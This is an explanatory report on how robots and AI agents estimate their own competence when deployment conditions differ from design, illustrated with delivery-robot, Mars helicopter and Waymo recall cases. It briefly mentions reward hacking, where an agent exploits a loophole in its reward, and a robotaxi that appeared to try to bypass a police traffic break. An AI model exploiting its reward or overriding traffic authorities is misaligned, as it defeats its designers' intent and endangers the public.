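# Agents that estimate their own competence when deployment differs from design

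## What competence and design assumptions mean for a robot

A robot's competence is how well it can meet a stated standard on a given task under given conditions. People judge each other's competence quickly and from little evidence, but this habit misleads them about machines, which can fail at things no person would find hard. One remedy is for the robot's software to estimate the robot's chance of success on each task. Researchers call this proficiency self-assessment, competency self-assessment or machine self-confidence. Such an estimate is most useful, and hardest to get right, when conditions differ from those the designers had in mind.

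Suppose a company develops a small delivery robot in a suburb of brick walls, hedges and wooden fences. The robot delivers food there for months without hitting anything. Then the company sends it downtown, and it drives into a pane of glass. The software has not changed. Its developers assumed that the sensors would detect anything solid enough to stop the robot, which was true in the suburb but not of the glass downtown.

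On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics robot smashed through the glass wall of a bus shelter in Chicago. The company said all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the wall, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567*. Serve later changed how its robots operate near bus shelters. Two days after the crash, a robot from another firm, Coco Robotics, hit a different shelter. Coco said this was its first collision with such a structure in more than a million miles of deliveries, Government Technology reported.

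### Agent, conditions, outcome and standard

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) divides such a situation into agent, context, outcome and standard. The agent is the set of algorithms, models and data that choose the robot's actions, including any approximations in them. The robot's wheels, cameras and processor are part of the context, not the agent, as are the street and the weather. Once the robot is in use, the context and the day's task together make up the deployment conditions. The agent's actions under those conditions produce outcomes, and a competence standard defines which outcomes are acceptable, such as delivering food to the door within 30 minutes without a collision.

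The question "is this robot competent?" has no answer until someone specifies the task and the conditions. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of a doughnut truck that must cross a road network before a motorcycle gang catches it. A proper statement of its competence would be that it can avoid the gang over a range of 80 km, with 200 kg of doughnuts, at no more than 50 km/h, while the roadside sensors that track the gang work between 0 and 30 °C. If the load doubles or the temperature rises above 30 °C, the statement may be false, even though the agent has not changed.

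Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams*, attribute "proficiency" to the robot together with its sensors, motors and computing resources, so a worn wheel makes the robot less proficient. If hardware is instead counted among the agent's operating conditions, the worn wheel means the same agent is working in worse conditions. Both approaches should give the same prediction for a given delivery.

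The evaluator compares outcomes with the standard and can be a dispatcher, an engineer or the agent itself. An agent's prediction of whether it will meet the standard is a self-estimate, ideally given as a probability.

### Where the assumptions sit

A design assumption is anything the designer took to be true of the environment, the hardware or the task, whether or not they wrote it down. Makers of automated vehicles write down some of their assumptions as an operational design domain, which lists the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions they designed the vehicle for. A sidewalk robot's domain might specify dry pavement, daylight and a top speed of 5 mph. The robot could be operating within that domain and still fail to detect a glass bus shelter, because its designer assumed that the sensors register every wall and may not have thought to list that assumption.

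Many planning agents hold their assumptions in a Markov decision process, or MDP. This is a model of a task with four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a reward, a number for how good or bad a step is. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

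V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where s is the starting state, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For the doughnut truck, a state is the position of the truck and the gang, and the actions are to go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. Israelsen and colleagues use illustrative rewards of −100 for each step on the road, −1,000 for capture and +1,000 for reaching the goal. Without the discount γ, if the direct road takes six steps, the rewards total 500, from five steps at −100 and a last step at +1,000. A safe detour of twelve steps totals −100. Capture on the third step of the direct road ends the run with a total of −1,200. If the model's probability of capture is 20%, the expected total for the direct road is 0.8 × 500 − 0.2 × 1,200 = 160, so the agent takes it. If the true probability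 is 50%, the expected total is −350 and the detour is better. The same error makes the agent's self-estimate wrong, since it predicts an 80% chance of arriving when the real chance is 50%.

That error was in the transition probabilities. The choice of states is also an assumption. Temperature, humidity and the health of the processor can all affect the delivery, but a state made of two positions includes none of them. It also leaves out history, because an MDP models the next state as depending only on the present state and action. That stops being accurate if the gang learns the truck's habits. The rewards encode what the designer thought the customer wanted. If they cover only time and capture, the truck has no reason to save fuel or obey a speed limit, and if a dispatcher adds those demands later, the policy will not have taken them into account.

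Designers also choose a solver, the algorithm that turns the model into a policy. The textbook method, value iteration, sweeps through every state and action until the values settle. It finds the best policy but is too slow for large problems, so designers often use approximate solvers. Monte Carlo tree search, for instance, simulates a sample of possible futures from the current state and improves its plan the longer it runs. Designers have to assume that the solver has enough time, which may not be true on a bigger road network.

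A learned policy may have no such list of parts to inspect. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands, which it has learned to do largely by imitating recorded demonstrations. Its design assumptions are implicit in that training data, which shows particular objects, camera angles and lighting. A distribution shift is any difference between the data or conditions used in design and those met in use. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a VLA called π0.5 succeeded in 91% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Success fell to 67% and 54% on two extensions of LIBERO that change things such as objects, layout, camera and lighting, and add some unfamiliar tasks.

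When an assumption breaks, the robot's probability of success changes, and its self-estimate has to track that change. The robot may still succeed, as when the gang's motorcycles break down and the truck gets through.

### Estimates before, during and after the task

An agent can estimate its competence before, during and after a task. Before the task, the estimate helps someone decide whether to assign it. During the task, it can prompt a change of plan or a call for help. An assessment afterwards helps the agent make its next prediction.

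In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) built all three into the software of a small humanoid robot. For each action, their agent stores a probability of success and the conditions that must hold before, throughout and after the action. For a plain sequence of actions, it can multiply the probabilities, so ten steps with a 98% chance of success each have only an 82% chance of all succeeding. While the robot works, the agent checks the conditions against sensor readings, and when an action ends, it updates that action's probability.

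*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) found that task failures fell when people received the robot's self-estimate before it set out. The tasks were short and simple, though, and according to the study, such an estimate can quickly become outdated on longer or more complex ones. Waiting for more evidence before making an estimate helps only up to a point. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tracked the confidence of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, through simulated attempts at tasks. The match between its confidence and its actual success improved sharply until about halfway through, then levelled off or worsened.

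Zollo and Zemel's score declines late because it averages the probabilities that OpenVLA assigns to the movements it selects. A robot that has knocked over the bottle it was meant to shelve may still have an obvious next movement, so the score can stay high even when the robot can no longer complete the task.

Uncertainty about one input or action differs from uncertainty about finishing the task. A delivery robot's vision system might give 55% to "kiosk" and 45% to "bus shelter" for the same object, but the robot steers round it either way and the food arrives. If the sensors register a pane of glass as open space, the robot reports no uncertainty and the delivery fails. Norton and colleagues add that an agent can be highly certain of failure, so low uncertainty is a poor indicator of likely success.

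### Calibration and discrimination

A good self-estimate has both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 80% of the attempts to which the agent gives an 80% chance of success should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to rank successful attempts above failed ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly picked success has a higher score than a randomly picked failure. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and guessing would give 0.5.

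The table shows ten invented deliveries. The third column shows the fraction of attempts that would succeed if the robot repeated each delivery many times under the same conditions.

| Delivery | Self-estimate | Long-run success rate | Met the standard this time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | 96% | 60% | Yes |
| 3 | 94% | 50% | Yes |
| 4 | 92% | 35% | No |
| 5 | 90% | 30% | No |
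| 6 | 88% | 20% | No |
| 7 | 86% | 15% | No |
| 8 | 84% | 10% | No |
| 9 | 82% | 6% | No |
| 10 | 80% | 4% | No |

Each of the three successes has a higher score than all seven failures, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. Yet every self-estimate is too high, the last by 76 percentage points.

Real evaluators do not have the third column, so they sort attempts into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of attempts that succeeded. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. This gives the expected calibration error (ECE). With two bins of five, the top half of the table has an average score of 94% and a success rate of 60%, while the bottom half has an average score of 84% and no successes, so the ECE is 59%. Ten attempts are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the ECE also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. Zollo and Zemel used 12 bins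 for 500 attempts.

Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking. Platt scaling uses attempts with known outcomes to fit an S-shaped curve that converts old scores into new ones. Because the curve preserves the order of the scores, the ranking stays essentially the same. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, applied it to a simulated navigation robot. The ECE dropped from 9.2% to 0.7%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.916 to 0.911. On a real robot arm arranging blocks, the uncorrected self-estimates had an ECE of 24.4% and an AUROC of 0.774, and rescaling again improved only the calibration.

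Rescaling cannot fix a score that ranks badly. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tested a score based on OpenVLA's least certain movement at each step and got an AUROC of 0.4485, slightly worse than guessing.

A low ECE can mislead, just as a high AUROC can. Huang and colleagues included a dummy predictor that gave every attempt the same probability of success, the overall success rate in earlier attempts. Its ECE was 0.017, better than the 0.062 of their own method. But its AUROC was exactly 0.5, compared with 0.876 for their method, so it could not tell which attempts would fail. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to distinguish successes from failures. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Their method scored 0.068 and the dummy predictor scored 0.094.

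### Measures in use

Norton and colleagues collect self-assessment measures that a robot or its evaluators can use, and group them under uncertainty, performance, time and events. Many simply record how the work is going: the share of subtasks complete, the number of repeated attempts or human interventions, the average time between failures. The agent still has to work out what these records imply for its current task. Three failed grasps, for example, may mean that the gripper is unsuited to the object or that somebody bumped the table.

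Other measures test the self-estimate directly. One compares predicted with actual completion time. Another, forecasting time, is the time between the prediction of a failure and the failure. A sidewalk robot moving at 5 mph covers a little over two metres a second, so a warning one second before it reaches the glass leaves about two metres to stop. A third measure gives separate rewards for a correct decision, an incorrect decision and a refusal to decide. An agent scores best on it by refusing the tasks it would have failed.

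The accuracy-versus-rejection curve plots success on accepted tasks against the share of tasks refused. In the ten deliveries above, accepting everything gives 30% success. Refusing the five with the lowest scores raises that to 60%, and refusing the lowest seven raises it to 100%. The curve depends only on how the scores rank the tasks, so the inflated probabilities don't affect it. However, a dispatcher who sends the robot out whenever it reports at least 80% would approve all ten deliveries, and seven would fail.

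Norton and colleagues caution that the measures differ in maturity, and that some still lack robust experimental validation.

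## Why design assumptions fail and why limited agents should judge their own competence

If a robot's competence never varied, its maker could measure it once, before release, and print the figure in the manual. Nobody would need a self-estimate. The case for one is that conditions change and designers cannot foresee every change. Israelsen and colleagues supply most of this argument. They base it on bounded rationality, which means choosing well with limited information, time and computing power. It goes like this:

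1. Designers have limited knowledge and time, so they model some of the factors that affect a task and leave out others.
2. Machines have limited computing power, so their software only approximates a solution even to the problem that the designers did model.
3. Nobody can guarantee that every resulting assumption will hold in every setting where someone uses the agent.
4. The agent's competence therefore varies with conditions, in ways that neither the design nor the tests before release can settle.
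5. Somebody has to decide, task by task, whether to rely on the agent, so an estimate made on the spot has value.

Israelsen and colleagues add that a sophisticated agent can depend on a very large number of assumptions, and that its designer cannot be certain beforehand which will matter.

The last step also requires that the agent can observe something during deployment that is relevant to its success and that the designers could not have known. Otherwise, an estimate made on the spot isn't useful. Agents can often observe such things, for example rain, a dragging wheel, or a road network larger than any in their tests. But a delivery robot whose sensors register glass as open space can't detect the problem, because its data look the same as on a clear pavement. Whether the requirement is met depends on the particular robot and failure, and can't be inferred from bounded rationality alone.

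### Simon's limited chooser

Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and artificial intelligence, started this line of thought. Economists of his day modelled a decision-maker who knows the available options, ranks all outcomes consistently and can calculate which option leads to the best outcome. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon proposed replacing this decision-maker with one who has only the information and computing ability of a real organism. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

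The next sixteen moves from a middle-game chess position, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. For two positions, Simon tried a method that requires less search. The player looks for outcomes that are clearly won, picks a move that seems to lead to one, and then checks the opponent's replies. This left fewer than 100 lines of play to examine in each position. The player gives up any guarantee of finding the best move and settles for a good one.

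Settling requires a standard for what is good enough, which Simon called an aspiration level. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above $15,000. Calculating the best minimum price would take nearly complete information about future offers, so an ordinary seller starts with a high minimum and adjusts it as offers come in. Simon suggested that, in general, the standard rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

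Simon concluded that a decision-maker's simplifications create discrepancies between the model and the real world, and that these discrepancies help explain how organisations behave. A robot's design assumptions create the same kind of discrepancy. In *Invariants of Human Behavior*, Simon (1990) later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task environment as one blade and the actor's computing ability as the other. A robot's competence likewise depends on both, so nobody can determine it by examining the software alone.

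Simon's (1996) *The Sciences of the Artificial* also suggests why tests can give so little warning. It describes an artefact as a meeting point between its inner workings and its surroundings. When the two fit, an observer learns little about the inner workings. A bridge serves as a level surface for traffic, and the properties of its materials show only when someone overloads it. Similarly, developers can watch a robot succeed for months in the conditions it was built for without learning where its limits are.

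In the 1955 paper, Simon wrote mainly about people and organisations, and only briefly suggested that his definitions might help in designing computers. He did not discuss engineers whose own limits end up inside a machine, or propose that a machine should predict its chance of success on a given task. His closest concept is the aspiration level, but a chooser who keeps falling short lowers that standard, whereas a dispatcher wants to keep it at 30 minutes and know how likely the robot is to meet it.

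### Reasoning about computation

Computer scientists have studied how a limited machine should use its computing time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares four notions of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, given its information. Because calculation takes time, no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A calculatively rational agent eventually works out what would have been the right action when it started thinking. The paper's example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent with metalevel rationality also chooses which calculations to run, weighing their benefit against the time they take. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that performs best on its hardware in its environment.

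Metareasoning means choosing which calculations to do, as the doughnut truck from the previous section can illustrate. The truck is at a junction, and its model gives the direct road an expected total of 160 and the detour −100. The figure for the direct road assumes a 20% chance of capture. Suppose this is an average over two situations. One time in five the gang is close and the chance of capture is 60%. Otherwise it is 10%. The truck already has the data to tell these situations apart, but it would need to run a longer simulation.

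The direct road is worth −520 when the gang is close and 330 when it isn't. With the simulation's answer, the truck would take the detour in the bad situation, and its average total would rise from 160 to

0.8 × 330 + 0.2 × (−100) = 244.

So the simulation is worth 84. If running it holds the truck at the junction for one step, with a penalty of 100, the truck should drive on without it. If the truck can run it on the way to the junction without a penalty, it should.

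Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied this kind of reasoning to the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Both programs used the same function to score positions, but theirs examined significantly fewer of them.

But every number in the truck's calculation comes from its model. If the gang has bought faster motorcycles, the simulation will run as intended and give the wrong answer. An agent can be excellent at deciding how long to think and still have no protection against a false design assumption.

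Bounded optimality has a similar gap. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, explained that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite set of programs, so one of them, or a small group tied for best, must do better than the rest. But "best" here applies to the class of environments the designer intends the machine to work in. Bounded optimality does not guarantee how well the program performs elsewhere, so the best program for the suburb may do poorly downtown.

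*Metareasoning*, an introduction to the field, divides the subject into control of computation and introspective monitoring of reasoning. An agent's estimates of its own competence are part of monitoring, though some work on control already needed them in a rudimentary form. For example, the agent in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* used incomplete knowledge of its own problem-solving performance to decide how much effort to put into a problem before acting. One application was in high-stakes medicine.

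Israelsen and colleagues start from the premise that designer and agent are both bounded, and ask how likely the conditions of a given task are to impair the agent's competence, and by how much. To answer this, they borrow from ordinary engineering, where designers compare a design's predicted behaviour with its requirements and trust it more when the margin is wide and the uncertainties are small.

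The argument applies more strongly to recent software agents. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts them with autonomous spacecraft, which follow mission plans with predefined branches for contingencies. An agent built on a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, can receive a goal in plain language and produce a course of action that did not exist beforehand. Its designers have supplied no complete model of the task, so they have no list of states to check for omissions.

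### How assumptions fail

Assumptions can fail in at least six ways. The examples below are hypothetical, and most of them extend the doughnut-truck problem.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The designer left out a factor | Heavy rain affects the roadside sensors, but the model has no variable for weather. |
| A parameter is wrong | The model gives the gang a top speed of 60 km/h, but it can do 90. |
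| The world has changed | The city has closed a bridge that is still on the truck's map. |
| Hardware has degraded | The processor overheats, so the planner runs fewer simulations before each turn. |
| Someone has extended the task beyond its purpose | The company starts sending wedding cakes, which potholes ruin. |
| Several tolerable deviations occur together | The pavement is a little wet and the processor is a little slow, so a robot stops too late. |

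The categories overlap. A closed bridge is a change in the world, but one could also say that the designer left road closures out of the model. The categories are mainly useful for working out what evidence an agent could have of each problem. An agent can time its own planner, so it should be fairly easy for it to notice an overheating processor. It may need several chases to discover that its assumed speed for the gang is wrong. If the designer left out the weather, the agent can't use its model to identify rain, although the model's predictions about the sensors may start to be wrong. With the wedding cakes, everything on the road may look normal because the relevant fact is in the dispatcher's order. The agent will miss that fact unless someone gives it the information in a form it can use.

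Combinations of deviations are hard to catch in testing because each deviation is harmless alone. Suppose a sidewalk robot travels at 5 mph, or 2.2 metres a second, and detects obstacles two metres ahead. It takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s², so it needs about 1.45 metres to stop. On wet pavement, braking falls to 1.9 m/s² and the stopping distance grows to 1.76 metres. With a slow processor on dry pavement, the reaction time is 0.35 seconds and the stopping distance is 1.78 metres. The robot passes both tests, but on wet pavement with a slow processor it needs 2.10 metres and hits the obstacle.

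Engineers could test that pair, but if ten conditions can each be normal or slightly off, there are 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all, and real conditions such as wetness vary by degree.

An agent can fail a task even when every design assumption holds. For example, an agent with a 95% chance of success still fails about one time in twenty. Israelsen and colleagues also mention reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in its reward and behaves in a way the designer never intended, without necessarily violating any assumption.

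### What a self-estimate is worth

A small example can quantify the last step of the argument. Suppose an agent scores 10 for a successful task, −50 for a failure, and −2 for calling a human, which leaves the task undone. Four-fifths of tasks take place in the conditions the designers expected, and the agent succeeds at 95% of these. It succeeds at 40% of the rest, where conditions differ.

On average, acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 in the designed conditions and 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 50 = −26 in the differing conditions. The table compares four ways of deciding when to act.

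| Policy | Average in designed conditions | Average in differing conditions | Average per task overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 7 | −26 | 0.4 |
| Always call a human | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Act only in designed conditions, with perfect self-knowledge | 7 | −2 | 5.2 |
| Act unless an imperfect monitor raises an alarm | 6.1 | −14 | 2.08 |

Perfect self-knowledge here means the agent can always tell which kind of conditions it is in, and so knows its true chance of success. It still fails one time in twenty when it acts. An agent that could foresee the result of every attempt would average 8.08, but no agent can reach that average by estimating probabilities.

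The imperfect monitor catches half of the differing cases and raises a false alarm in 10% of the ordinary ones. That is hardly impressive, yet it raises the average from 0.4 to 2.08. If a monitor catches a share d of the differing cases and raises false alarms in a share f of the others, the average is

0.4 + 4.8d − 7.2f.

Each differing case the monitor catches improves the result by 24, from −26 to −2, and these cases make up a fifth of the total. Each false alarm, which can occur only in the other four-fifths, worsens the result by 9, from 7 to −2. The monitor therefore helps only if its catch rate is more than 1.5 times its false-alarm rate. A monitor that raised alarms at random would have equal rates, so it would make things worse.

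The monitor's value also depends on how often deployment conditions differ from design. If it has a catch rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, it helps only when conditions differ in more than about 7% of tasks. If they differ in just 2%, an agent that always acts averages 6.34, and adding the monitor lowers the average to 5.70.

The value of self-knowledge also depends on the penalty for failure. If the penalty were 10, acting in the differing conditions would have an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, the same as calling a human. Even perfect self-knowledge would then add nothing, because a self-estimate in this example is useful only when it leads to a better choice.

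### Making the agent robust instead

The money spent on a monitor could instead go towards making the agent succeed in more conditions. Simon says a designer can do this by insulating the inner workings from the surroundings, using feedback to correct disturbances, or having the device predict and adapt to them. His example is the ship's chronometer, a clock that keeps accurate time on a rolling deck. If a clock can do that, a sailor doesn't need a warning that the waves may have made it inaccurate.

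In the worked example, raising the success rate in differing conditions from 40% to 54% gains as much as adding the imperfect monitor, and raising it to 80% gains as much as perfect self-knowledge. At 80%, an agent that always acts also completes more of the work. It finishes 92% of all tasks, while an agent with perfect self-knowledge but no improvement in robustness finishes 76% and leaves a fifth of all tasks for someone else.

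However, chronometer makers could design for a ship's rolling because they knew about it. A designer generally has to identify a disturbance, or at least a range of them, to protect against it. A monitor can sometimes respond to a symptom that many disturbances share, such as wheels that keep turning while the robot stands still, even if nobody has listed the causes. Robust designs can also fail when deviations combine. In the braking example, two small deviations used up the robot's margin of more than half a metre.

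This reply works best for failures that do serious harm, are hard to anticipate and are likely to leave some trace in the agent's data. For a known and common problem, such as sensors that miss glass, a better sensor is the more obvious fix. Robustness can also remove the reason for a monitor. If engineers raise the success rate in differing conditions to 70%, an agent that always acts averages 4.0, and adding the same imperfect monitor lowers the average to 3.88 because its false alarms now lose more than its catches save. Perfect self-knowledge would still raise the average to 5.2, so a monitor can help a more robust agent, but it has to be more accurate.

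### Restricting where the agent works

Another option is to keep the agent out of conditions that might defeat it, or to keep those conditions away from the agent. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) uses hospitals as an example. Staff try to prevent infections by keeping the hospital sterile, rather than monitoring every patient constantly and treating infections when they become severe. They wash, wear gloves and disinfect surfaces on a schedule, whether or not a surface is contaminated, and would continue even if the hospital had no patients for a while. Their work keeps the assumption of sterility true, so surgeons don't have to test it before every operation.

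As Russell and Subramanian recount, Levesque and Brachman suggested in 1987 that environments should be simple enough for a machine to compute the ideal action in time, and Doyle and Patil argued strongly against this in 1991.

A restriction can do the same job as a monitor. Suppose a company bans its robot from working in rain or darkness and sends those jobs to people at the same cost of 2. If the ban covers half of the differing cases and a tenth of the ordinary ones, the average cost is again 2.08. The company decides in advance which jobs to send to people, so it doesn't have to run extra software on the robot.

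But a rule made in advance can use only what its author knew at the time. If rain starts halfway through a delivery, a person or the robot has to notice. A rule about rain and darkness also wouldn't cover a glass bus shelter on a dry afternoon. And tight restrictions would remove much of the value of the agents that Foster describes, which appeal to users because they can take on unfamiliar tasks.

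Restricting an agent's operating conditions is probably the better choice where one owner controls the whole site, as in a warehouse with fixed lighting and marked lanes. A delivery company cannot control a city's pavements that way. It can still rule out conditions it knows to be bad, and the agent's self-estimate is then needed for those that nobody thought to exclude.

### The limits of the estimator

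A self-estimator is also a program with limited computing power, written by designers with limited knowledge, and making the estimate takes resources from the task. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied this tradeoff as a question of how to divide time between planning a solution and carrying it out. Russell and Subramanian note that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original problem. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved hardness results for three versions of that decision, which they argue most real metareasoning systems would have to handle. Israelsen and colleagues warn that a program checking every design assumption could easily use more computing resources than the agent it was checking.

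The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raised a related puzzle about a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory of ideal choice requires this person to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking but suspected that it would lead to paradox. An agent that has to work out whether thinking is worthwhile might first have to work out whether that question is worth answering, and so on.

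An estimator doesn't have to solve these problems optimally, though. In the worked example, a monitor that misses half of the differing cases still adds 1.68 per task, so it is worth running if its overhead is less than that. Encouragingly, Russell and Wefald's Othello program won even though it treated each calculation as the last one before a move, a simplification they showed to be untenable in general. Designers can also do some of the work beforehand. Russell and Wefald developed a general method for precomputing parts of an agent's metareasoning so that it can make quick estimates while it runs.

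Under bounded optimality, the designer compares complete programs, including any self-estimator, that could run on the same hardware. One program might spend 5% of its computing time estimating its own competence, while another spends all of it on planning. The better design is the one that gets better results in the intended environments. This approach can stop the regress because neither agent has to justify its own thinking at every level.

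The comparison still depends on the intended environments, because the monitor's 50% catch rate is also a design assumption. This is a more serious problem than the computing it requires. An estimator usually has the same designers as the agent, and often the same sensors and model. Suppose half of the differing cases involve rain, which the monitor always detects, and the other half involve glass, which it never detects. The company then moves the robot to a dry district where all the differing cases involve glass. If those cases still make up a fifth of deliveries, the monitor catches none of them but still raises false alarms, and the average falls to −0.32 per task, compared with 0.4 without the monitor.

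## Evidence of the gap between designed and encountered conditions in robotics

The worked example in the previous section used hypothetical figures. It assumed that conditions differ from the design in a fifth of tasks, and that the agent's success rate then falls from 95% to 40%. Evidence about the real figures comes from accident investigations, records of robots at work and controlled tests. Investigators can trace a failure to a particular assumption, but one case doesn't show how common such failures are. Field records give a count of failures, usually with many causes mixed together. Controlled tests measure how much success drops when one condition changes, but only for changes that a researcher thought of.

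### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA sent the small helicopter Ingenuity to Mars as a technology demonstration. Engineers designed it for up to five test flights in 30 days, but it flew 72 times over almost three years. Its rotor blades broke on the last flight, on 18 January 2024. *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (NASA JPL, 2024) describes the findings of an investigation by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the company AeroVironment.

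The Ingenuity helicopter estimated its speed with a downward-facing camera that tracked visual features on the ground. Its designers assumed flat ground with plenty of texture, such as pebbles. That assumption was good enough for the first five flights. By the 72nd, Ingenuity had reached a part of Jezero Crater full of steep sand ripples, where the camera had few features to track.

Ingenuity was meant to make a short vertical hop. It climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began its descent 19 seconds after takeoff. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features. The helicopter needed good velocity estimates because it could land safely only within narrow limits on vertical and horizontal speed. In the most likely reconstruction, Ingenuity hit the slope of a ripple while moving sideways too fast, then pitched and rolled. The sudden movement overloaded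 the spinning blades, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip.

Investigators of Ingenuity's crash had no eyewitnesses, and the data fit more than one sequence of events. SpaceNews reported that Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, named bland terrain as the root cause, "possibly in combination with high local slopes". The crash may therefore have involved two false assumptions, that the terrain would be textured and that it would be flat, and investigators can't separate their effects from a single crash.

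Ingenuity's navigation system had already had trouble tracking smooth sand on flight 70, four weeks before flight 72, according to NASA JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024). The helicopter survived flight 70, and an estimate made before the last takeoff could have taken that trouble into account. A warning 20 seconds into flight 72 would have been much less useful, because the helicopter was already in the air and had to land somewhere nearby. Even a good estimate might not have changed the decision to fly, because the mission was already 66 flights past its original plan and NASA could reasonably have accepted a higher risk.

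### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Ingenuity failed in a place far outside its original mission, whereas Waymo's robotaxis failed to handle a lane closed for construction, which every freeway driver encounters. Waymo first offered driverless freeway rides to some customers on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026.

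In June, Waymo filed a defect report on the spring's failures with NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, and amended it in July (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises another report on closed lanes, which Waymo filed in November. Together, the reports describe a cycle of failures and fixes.

| Date in 2026 | Failure | Waymo's response |
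|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again, began a software update on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
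| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane events | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued a recall |

In Phoenix, the false assumption was that the software would recognise a ramp-closure sign and obey it. The cause of the Bay Area failures is less clear. Waymo's June report attributes them to the cars wrongly giving more weight to avoiding another hazard than to staying out of the closed lane, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

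If the software recognised the zone but then ranked it too low, its data contained the relevant fact and a monitor could have used it. If the software didn't recognise the zone, a self-estimate based on the same data would probably have been as high as on an open road.

The June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. This last change is a simple way to act on uncertainty, since the car can slow down before it is sure it's in a zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

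More cars entered closed lanes in the autumn. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, the 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three cars drove into closed lanes three days later. These incidents don't prove that the updates had no effect. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the failure rate fell without knowing how many closed lanes the cars encountered before and after each update.

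According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the ban by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took effect on 11 November, and a spokesperson cited repeated entries into construction zones despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events. The DMV also cited a car that appeared to try to bypass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas and paused it in all five.

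Press reports give different totals for these recalls, partly because they mix up the June and November filings. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- or sixth-generation system, according to Rivers. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave the June figure of 3,871 for November. The reports list at least 24 cases of a car entering a closed lane or construction zone: six events in Phoenix, seven cars in the Bay Area, eight events in the autumn and three cars on 9 November. The true number is higher, because the June report also refers to "other events" without counting them.

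### Instructions that outlast the signal

Waymo's other November recall concerned police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers says the defect was that cars failed to stay stopped for hand signals. The false assumption was probably that an instruction lapses when the car can no longer see the person who gave it. A human driver would usually wait for the officer to reappear. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

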